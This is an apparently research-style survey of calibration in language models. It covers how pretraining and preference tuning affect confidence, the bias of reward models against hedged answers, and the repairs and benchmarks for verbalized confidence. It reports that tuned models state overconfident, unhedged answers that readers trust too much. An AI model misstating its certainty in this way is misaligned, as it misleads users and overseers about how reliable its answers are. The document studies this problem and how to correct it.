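Good calibration also depends on the prompt format, and questions in real deployments aren't formatted as carefully as they are in these tests. All of Nakkiran's prompts contained five solved examples. In 2022 tests, calibration was worse without such examples and worse still when "none of the above" was an answer option.

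More recent work has tried to use the calibration of base models. *SupportCal* (2026) found base models generally better calibrated than their tuned versions on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its tuned version. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had base models score the answers of their tuned versions, across five sizes of Qwen3 and five datasets. These scores did worse than checking how often the tuned model agreed with itself. The theory gives no reason to expect them to do better, since it covers a base model's confidence only in its own answers.

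### What this means for the 2021 requests

On these results, base models meet the first request, calibration on typical data, for question answering. They also meet part of the fourth, since the answers in the Apple tests were free-form, though short. Neither study had to recalibrate the base models. Kadavath and colleagues changed the prompt, and Nakkiran and colleagues changed how they measured confidence. The 2021 roadmap had asked for research on calibration methods, but this calibration came from pretraining on the log loss, which developers would have used anyway.

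Pretraining does much less for the other two requests. The theory's main assumption no longer holds under distribution shift, so the theory offers no assurance there. A confidence that exists only as a share of 50 samples is also not expressed in language, so a person who reads a single answer from a base model cannot see it.

Few people read a pretrained model's probabilities, because companies tune their models before release. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF-tuned versions, which looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this.

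## What preference tuning does to confidence

Base models are trained with log loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities. Preference tuning replaces it with a score for the text of each answer. The score does not depend on the probability the model gave that answer, so it does not reward 60% confidence over 100%.

### One question under two objectives

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everything the model has learned implies that A is right with probability 0.6. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. As in the earlier example with a test result, the expected log loss is lowest when $q$ matches that probability, at 0.6. Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

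$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This rises in a straight line until $q$ reaches 1.

| Probability given to A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.600 |

The model with the highest reward answers A every time ($q = 1$) and is right 60% of the time, so its overconfidence on such questions is 0.4. It would also end at $q = 1$ on a question where A is right with probability 0.95, so its probabilities would no longer show which question is riskier. The same happens when the reward measures something other than correctness, because expected reward is always an average of the scores weighted by the model's probabilities, and putting all the weight on the highest score maximises that average.

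Training rarely goes that far. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength $\beta$ that the developer chooses. Under this penalty, the best probability for an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr)$$

DPO has the same optimum but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The model stays close to its starting probabilities when $\beta$ is large and approaches the extreme case in the table as $\beta$ shrinks.

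### Comparisons before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows reliability diagrams for the base model and the post-trained model on a subset of MMLU, covering all four options of each question. OpenAI described the base model as highly calibrated and wrote that post-training hurt calibration significantly.

Lost knowledge probably didn't cause the worse calibration. The base and tuned versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions from the professional and school exams that OpenAI used elsewhere in the report. But OpenAI gave no numerical calibration error for either plot and withheld the details of its training method, so outsiders cannot tell how much calibration worsened or which step of post-training caused it.

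In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the miscalibration of Anthropic's RLHF-tuned model by using a single temperature of 2.5 across three different evaluations. They had expected the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They also pointed to earlier measurements of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

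The penalty formula suggests why one temperature can work. The earlier two-answer question illustrates this if each answer's reward is its chance of being right and $\beta$ is 1/3, a value chosen to fit a temperature of 2.5.

| Confidence before tuning | After tuning | After dividing the logits by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

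Tuning inflates every confidence but keeps their order. Adjusting the temperature undoes most of the inflation, though it lowers the highest confidences slightly too much. This is only an idealised picture of what may have happened to Anthropic's model, because real reward models do not score answers by their exact chance of being right.

The tuned models in both of these tests had been through several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Their theory gives reason to expect calibration after any training on the log loss, which includes supervised fine-tuning. It gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or RLHF, but does not rule it out. With confidence again measured by agreement among sampled answers, the DPO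 version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Across their wider set of tuned models, most of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

One model lineage is weak evidence that supervised fine-tuning leaves calibration intact, and *BaseCal* gives some evidence that it does not. *BaseCal* tested Olmo2, a model family with a published checkpoint from each stage of training, and found that every stage of post-training worsened calibration on trivia questions. The two results may differ because the confidence measures differ. *BaseCal* averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and this average is not the chance that the answer is right. If four of an answer's five tokens are near certain and the fifth, the name that was asked for, has a probability of 0.5, the average is about 0.9. Nakkiran's theory does not cover such averages. Supervised fine-tuning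 also uses far less text than pretraining, so a model can overfit its examples, as the image classifiers of 2017 did. The evidence that DPO harms calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that supervised fine-tuning does not.

Tuned models can still be well calibrated. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested the tuned GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice medical questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

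The medical comparison is consistent with OpenAI's plots, since both of its models were tuned and the GPT-4 base model may have been even better calibrated. It shows that a preference-tuned model can still give useful probabilities. A more accurate model also has less room for overconfidence, because average confidence cannot exceed 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average, however it was tuned.

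### Why hedged answers lose

Rewards concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, whether or not those answers mention confidence. Separately, if human raters or reward models give lower scores to answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", tuning will make these phrases rarer, even in answers where they belong.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this effect in models, reward models and the preference data itself. They first gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 MMLU questions under 49 different prompts. The models almost never expressed certainty unless asked to. When asked, six of the nine produced significantly more expressions of certainty than of doubt. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Confidently worded answers were right more often, but only 53% of the time.

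In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised version produced more hedges than confident phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. LLaMA-2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators favoured plain statements and disliked hedges, but they did not favour expressions of certainty.

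The gap in the human data is small, and the comparison does not control for answer quality, so annotators may have rejected some hedged answers because those answers were worse. Testing openings without answers cannot show whether a reward model would pass over a correct answer because it was hedged.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* on five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking at the time and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the options. In their view, a sensible reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

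All five models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Putting the hedge before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The experiment holds the answer fixed, so quality cannot explain the penalty. The results show that newer reward models still have the problem. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these rewards, so they did not measure how much of the bias a tuned model inherits.

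Preference tuning also distorts numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied verbalized confidence, here a score from 0 to 10 that the model writes after its answer. They added random confidence scores to answers in a benchmark for reward models, then compared the same answer with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. On a set of common-sense questions, preference-tuned models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the supervised versions of those models gave a wider spread.

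Standard RLHF lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in most of Leng and colleagues' comparisons on Llama3-8B, although they write that it made calibration error worse. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, ECE fell from 0.437 before RLHF to 0.257 after, and accuracy rose by almost the same amount, from 55% to 74%. Accuracy and ECE add up to nearly 1 both before and after RLHF, as one would expect if both models claimed near certainty on almost every problem. RLHF improved the answers, and the stated confidence had little room left to rise.

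### How people respond to the wording

Zhou and colleagues also tested how confident wording affects readers. Participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and the start of a reply from an imagined AI agent, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on both confident replies and plain statements about 90% of the time, but looked up the answer after about 90% of hedged replies. Readers took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, so the plain style that reward models score highest has much the same effect as an explicit claim to be sure.

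In longer games of 50 rounds, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. With a well-calibrated agent, they soon learned to trust its wording and made the right choice in 97% of rounds. When the agent gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated from then on, participants made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. When it instead hedged five right answers, they made the right choice in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones.

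People recovered from an agent that was too cautious but did not fully recover from one that was too confident. Each version had only 25 participants, all in the United States, and little is at stake in a quiz on capital cities. Still, the result suggests that annotators' mild dislike of hedges may harm users more than the hedges would.

### Repairs and what they need

Temperature scaling is still the easiest way to correct miscalibration, but it requires access to the model's logits and a suitable labelled set. It also cannot change the words of an answer.

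Changing the reward can change the confidence a model states. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. In one, they took the preferred and rejected answers from existing comparisons and attached random high and low confidence scores to each. They then trained the reward model further to score the preferred answer higher when it came with high confidence and the rejected answer higher when it came with low confidence. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with the ordinary reward model.

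The other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. With $\hat r$ the score for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ a running average of past scores and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

The reward is higher when an above-average answer comes with high confidence or a below-average answer comes with low confidence. On the common-sense questions, answered directly, this reward lowered ECE from 0.173 after standard RLHF to 0.046.

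Both methods use the reward model's score for an answer as a proxy for correctness, so they need no labels. Neither gives a model an incentive to state 60%. The adjusted reward is linear in $s$, so when a model's expected score is above average, claiming 100% maximizes its expected reward, for the same reason that always answering A is best in the example above. Fixing this would require a reward based on a proper scoring rule.

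When Llama3-8B had to answer GSM8K problems directly, it got about 11% right, and its ECE stayed above 0.80 with either method. On the common-sense questions, AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, so the repaired scores were lower on average but hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model without retraining it. They average its internal activations over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, take the difference as a direction $\mathbf p$ of length 1, and remove that direction from each new activation $\mathbf h$:

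$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, all five models penalised hedges less. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones when their ranking of the answers was correct, but now scored hedged answers higher when it was wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The same method worked less consistently on explicit labels of low, medium and high confidence. For one model it raised the correlation between correctness and the label with the highest reward from 0.18 to 0.39. For another it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the direction it removed also carried information about correctness.

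### Borrowing confidence from the base model

If base models are calibrated and tuned models are not, the base model may be able to supply calibrated confidence for the tuned model's answers. *BaseCal* does this in two ways, both of which leave the tuned model to write the answers. ReEval passes the answer through the base model and averages the probabilities the base model gives to the answer's tokens, which requires running a second model. Proj avoids the extra run by learning a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's final state on the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities.

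Neither ReEval nor Proj uses labelled answers. Over five question sets and three model families, ECE was on average 42.90% lower with ReEval and 35.32% lower with Proj than with the best other label-free methods.

| Question set | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature scaling (labels) | Proj (no labels) | ReEval (no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.249 | 0.246 |
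| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.209 | 0.187 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

On trivia and multiple choice, calibrating with the base model works nearly as well as calibrating with labelled data. On the other three sets, it removes roughly half of the error and leaves an ECE too high for any monitor to rely on. Temperature scaling did better in eleven of the twelve free-form tests across all three model families, so it is the better first choice when some answers can be labelled.

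In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the base model only to choose a temperature. They compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, converting the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the four options of a multiple-choice question. When the two models chose the same option, their layers barely differed, but the tuned model's final confidence was higher. When they chose different options, their layers diverged sharply at one point in the middle of the network.

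The base model's confidence is a poor guide when the tuned model has changed its answer. If tuning taught the model something new, the base model gives the new, correct answer a low probability, and copying that probability would make the tuned model underconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature to two targets. Where the models agree, the fit mainly matches the base model's final probabilities, and where they diverge, it matches how evenly the base model's support for its answer is spread over the later layers.

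The method reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma-3-27B. A temperature fitted on labelled answers gave an ECE of 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model. After fitting, the method needs no base model, but it was tested only on multiple-choice questions.

Such methods need the base model's weights, which often only the developer has. They also look less promising for reasoning models, given the poor results on Qwen3 mentioned earlier.

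### Lost information or a distorted reading

Distorted confidence can be repaired if the information behind it is still in the model. The temperature results suggest that it is, because dividing the logits by one number adds almost no information. If tuning had erased the difference between questions the model would probably get right and those it would probably get wrong, no single temperature could restore calibration at every level of confidence.

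*BaseCal* gives more direct evidence. Proj uses only the tuned model's internal state, yet for the Llama and Olmo2 models its ECE on TriviaQA and MMLU was within 0.01 of the ECE from running the base model (ReEval). For Qwen2.5-7B the gap was larger, about 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU. The Brier scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are more informative, because every method judged the same answers. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling with labelled data scored 0.170 and ReEval 0.172, so the tuned model's own probabilities, once rescaled, were about as useful as the base model's. On MMLU, temperature scaling scored 0.202, ReEval 0.147 and Proj 0.150. All three had an ECE below 0.04 there, so nearly all of the gap in Brier score comes from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The tuned model's output probabilities had lost some of this ability, and a linear map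 recovered most of it from the layer just before the output.

For short questions and ordinary amounts of preference tuning, the damage therefore seems to be mostly a distortion of the model's probabilities that rescaling can correct. Confidence expressed in words is harder to correct. An AUROC below 0.6 means that it barely separates right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling helps little, and an answer without any hedge gives nothing to rescale. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot repair. The two-answer example shows how that could happen. Once questions with a 60% and a 95% chance of a right answer both end at a probability of 1, no adjustment of the output can tell them apart.

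## Confidence that a model states in words

The simplest remedy for unhedged answers is to ask the model how sure it is. Verbalized confidence, whether a number or a hedge, requires no repeated sampling and no access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold. The 2021 list also calls for uncertainty in this form. But the tests below collect one probability per answer or per option, not a contingent forecast like the one the list calls for.

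### Ways of asking

Researchers have to choose a scale for the confidence and where in the reply the model states it. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), models answered very hard questions with an explanation, an answer and then a confidence between 0% and 100%. The prompt in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. In the multiple-choice tests of *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), the model gives every option a probability, and the probabilities should add up to 1.

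A model can also pick from a few confidence labels, such as "low" or "high". The researcher then converts each label to the midpoint of an interval, so "high" might cover 60% to 80% and count as 70%.

Plain hedges such as "I'm not sure" are the hardest to score because there is no agreed number for them. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies with such phrases because they had not set a scoring rule in advance. Their results therefore leave out the wording that users are most likely to see in conversation.

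A model can state its confidence in the same reply as its answer or in a separate step. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, the model receives a question and an answer, is told in the prompt that the answer is its own, and replies only with a probability. When a reply starts with reasoning, the confidence comes last and can depend on how the reasoning went.

### How stated confidence differs from token probability

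When a question has many correct answers, a model divides token probability among them, as it did among paraphrases in Jiang and colleagues' tests. A model asked to name any prime number below 208 may be certain to name a prime and still give "7" a probability of 5%, because it could have written dozens of others. A stated confidence is supposed to describe the claim, so it can be high even when many other answers are correct.

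Reasoning distorts token probabilities in the other direction. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned a full comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, but because of this problem they reported it only as a side analysis. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and usually had a slightly higher ECE.

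Models usually state their confidence as a round number. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models and fewer than 1% for token probabilities. Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm by itself. Crowding near the top of the scale, which Leng and colleagues saw after preference tuning, does more harm because it leaves few distinct values for separating good answers from bad ones.

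The stated number is also generated text, so a model trained on human writing could produce "90%" because people write "90%" in similar places, without drawing on anything that tracks whether its answer is right. Testing for this requires a task on which the model's strengths differ from a person's.

### GPT-3 and CalibratedMath

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests GPT-3's stated confidence on arithmetic. The 175-billion-parameter base model did better than most people on a computer security quiz but failed at problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so copying how sure people sound would not make it calibrated. The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 types of arithmetic question, divided further by number of digits and number format.

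Lin and colleagues held GPT-3's answers fixed and trained it only to state its confidence in them. For each narrow group of questions, they collected 100 answers and labeled every answer in the group with the share that were right. For example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label was 19% because it got only about 19% of such questions right. These labels are crude, since an easy question in a hard group gets a low one. They stopped training after about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples, when fitting the group averages more closely no longer improved the confidence stated for individual answers.

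All the training questions involved addition or subtraction. One test set contained multiplication and division, and the second contained questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the second test set, so a calibrated model would have to become much more confident on that set without further training.

Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with two token probabilities. The first, the answer probability, is the probability GPT-3 gave to its answer. For the second, the true/false probability, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge its answer and took the probability of the word "True". The constant in the last row is a single confidence used for every question, chosen because it scored best on the training questions. Calibration error here is ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

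| Source of confidence | Brier, many correct answers | Calibration error, many correct answers | Brier, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated band | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Answer probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| True/false probability | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
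| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated confidence was clearly the best on questions with many correct answers, though it was still too low. On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant, and both token probabilities beat it. Lin and colleagues write that the stated confidence generalised well to both sets, but only the first result gives much support for this.

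The reverse experiment, training on multiplication and division, gave a weaker result. On the questions with many answers, the stated number's Brier score was 0.363, about as bad as the answer probability's 0.374. GPT-3 rarely got more than half of a training group right, so few labels exceeded 50%. The fine-tuned model seems to state only numbers that appeared in its training data, which would keep it from expressing high confidence, such as 80%, if it had hardly ever seen such labels.

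"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also tested whether GPT-3 had merely learned to print its token probabilities. Two results count against this explanation. The stated confidence did much better than the answer probability on questions with many answers, and on multiplication and division the two agreed only moderately about which groups of questions were hard. A simple rule about difficulty didn't fully explain the result either. A small statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score of 0.177 on multiplication and division, compared with 0.127 for the stated confidence band (lower is better). On questions with many answers, the scores were close, at 0.297 for the small model and 0.290 for the stated band.

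GPT-3 may have had some information about its own reliability before fine-tuning. Putting fifty examples in the prompt gave nearly the same calibration as fine-tuning, and fifty examples can cover only a small share of the question types. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The ordinary meaning of the confidence labels seems to have mattered little, because the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest".

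### Asking without training

In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen prompted GPT-3 to state its uncertainty about simple trivia, using examples in the prompt. Later researchers studied the tuned chat models that companies offer through an interface, often without providing token probabilities. The best-known early studies are *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, which appeared in 2023 and again in 2024.

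In their summary of this work, ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that asking a model for a probability can give a meaningful estimate, even without access to the model's internals. Xiong and colleagues found that the stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. Asking for a probability is now the standard way to test commercial models, since the same prompt works on all of them.

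### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. They registered their main analyses beforehand, which limited their freedom to choose a favorable measure after seeing the data. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

Nine points is an average, and the results for two OpenAI models, the chat model GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, show that the figure varies widely between tests.

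| Question set | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: stated | o3: correct | o3: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school exam | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Judging a supplied answer | 52% | 76% | 52% | 54% |
| Predicting age at death | 55% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| True/false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Reading questions from a college entrance exam | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| School science questions | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

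GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on the reading questions. The o3 model was underconfident on most sets, and its largest calibration error came on the reading questions, where it was right 98% of the time. The logic puzzle results are the least certain, because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model answered in a usable format. In the second row, about half of the supplied answers were deliberately false, so the 52% is the share that were true, not a measure of difficulty. Overconfidence in that row means believing too many of the supplied answers.

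Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

Comparing different question sets is weak evidence for this effect, because they differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model reads a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, predicts the age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables supply the true probability. For a guess $k$, a margin $r$, a minimum age $a$ and a sex $s$,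 it is

$$p(k,r \mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ once there. A forecast can thus be scored against a known probability, without the noise of single outcomes.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. On a straight line through these two points, stated confidence is about 29% plus 0.56 times the true probability. If a model always followed this line, the gap between its stated confidence and the true probability would depend only on the difficulty of the test.

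| Accuracy on the test | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | +24 points |
| 30% | 46% | +16 |
| 50% | 57% | +7 |
| 66% | 66% | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | −6 |
| 95% | 82% | −13 |

The model in this table would look badly overconfident on a hard exam and, on average, perfectly calibrated on one where it scored 66%, even though its confidence relates to its accuracy in the same way on both. The same would happen if the exam stayed fixed and the model learned more of the answers. A better-informed model would have a steeper line, with a slope closer to 1.

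Reasoning models did have steeper lines on LifeEval. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of recall and found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no such signs, but their hard-easy effect was much weaker than that of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3, which showed no signs of recall. Memory is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

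### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen newer models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and keep private. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter require precise calculation, and another the recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The answers to the rest are out of reach for anyone who was not there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

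One study ranked fifteen models by Brier score and used a calibrated random guesser as the baseline. The guesser picks one of four options, states 25% confidence and is right a quarter of the time, so its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the models scored worse.

A random guesser is a fairly high bar for the Brier score. A model that states its average accuracy $a$ every time, like the 69% forecaster in the worked example, scores $a(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy this is 0.25, worse than the guesser's score, even though the model answers far more questions correctly. The fourth column of the table gives $a(1-a)$ for each model as a fairer baseline. The models in the last five rows did worse than the guesser.

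| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it had stated its average accuracy every time | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
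| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its own baseline. Nearly all its stated values were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about as well as they would have by stating the same confidence every time, so their stated confidence was of little use on these questions.

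Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated, though the evidence for this is weak. Its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals, and the difference in ECE is about as large as the variation between Gemini's runs. The comparison with the baselines is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its baseline score by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 28%, so more of Gemini's good result came from its accuracy.

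The human tester cut the baseline by half and had the lowest ECE of all. The tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Still, this volunteer judged single answers at least as well as the two leading models, despite being less accurate than either.

The stronger models answered the supposedly unanswerable questions correctly far more than a quarter of the time, even though they mostly stated 25% confidence, as the prompt suggests for a guess. The wrong options may have given clues to the answers, although the human tester scored 28%, close to chance. The models' use of 25% also shows how much the prompt can shape stated confidence, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues list among the limits of their test. The questions are private, so outsiders cannot check either point.

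### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest stated-confidence errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions with short, checkable answers. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 problem list, was one of its organisers. Every score comes with an RMS calibration error in percentage points, so an error of 89 is 0.89 on the scale used above.

Phan and colleagues reported errors between 73 and 89 for the first eight models, none of which got more than 13.4% right. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, kept a leaderboard afterwards. The last four rows below use the leaderboard's figures of 18 February 2026, as reproduced in a wiki article also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence on every question.

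| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 95 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Calibration errors fell by almost half in about a year, but much of the drop came from higher accuracy. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 41 points and error fell by 38. The newer model's error of 50 is close to the 54 it would have had by claiming certainty every time. The Claude models' error also fell by 38 points, but their accuracy rose by only 30, so accuracy alone doesn't explain their improvement. The average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the RMS gap, so Claude Opus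 4.6's stated confidence must have averaged at most about 80%, which is still far too high for a model that answered a third of the questions correctly.

The organisers' choice of questions inflates these errors. They tried each candidate on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and kept mostly those that the models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If an exam keeps only the 400 it missed, and the model repeats its answers, it will get none right and look overconfident by 60 points. The filter can't explain all of the error, since models that weren't used in it also had large errors (87 for Grok 2 and 80 for o3-mini). But different models tend to fail on the same questions, so the filter probably affected those models too.

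Two smaller features can also make models look more overconfident. If a reply contains no confidence, the grading prompt counts it as 100%. The answer key also has errors, so a confident correct answer can count as overconfident. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions, and the organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. These errors hardly mattered when models got 3% right, but they matter more as scores rise.

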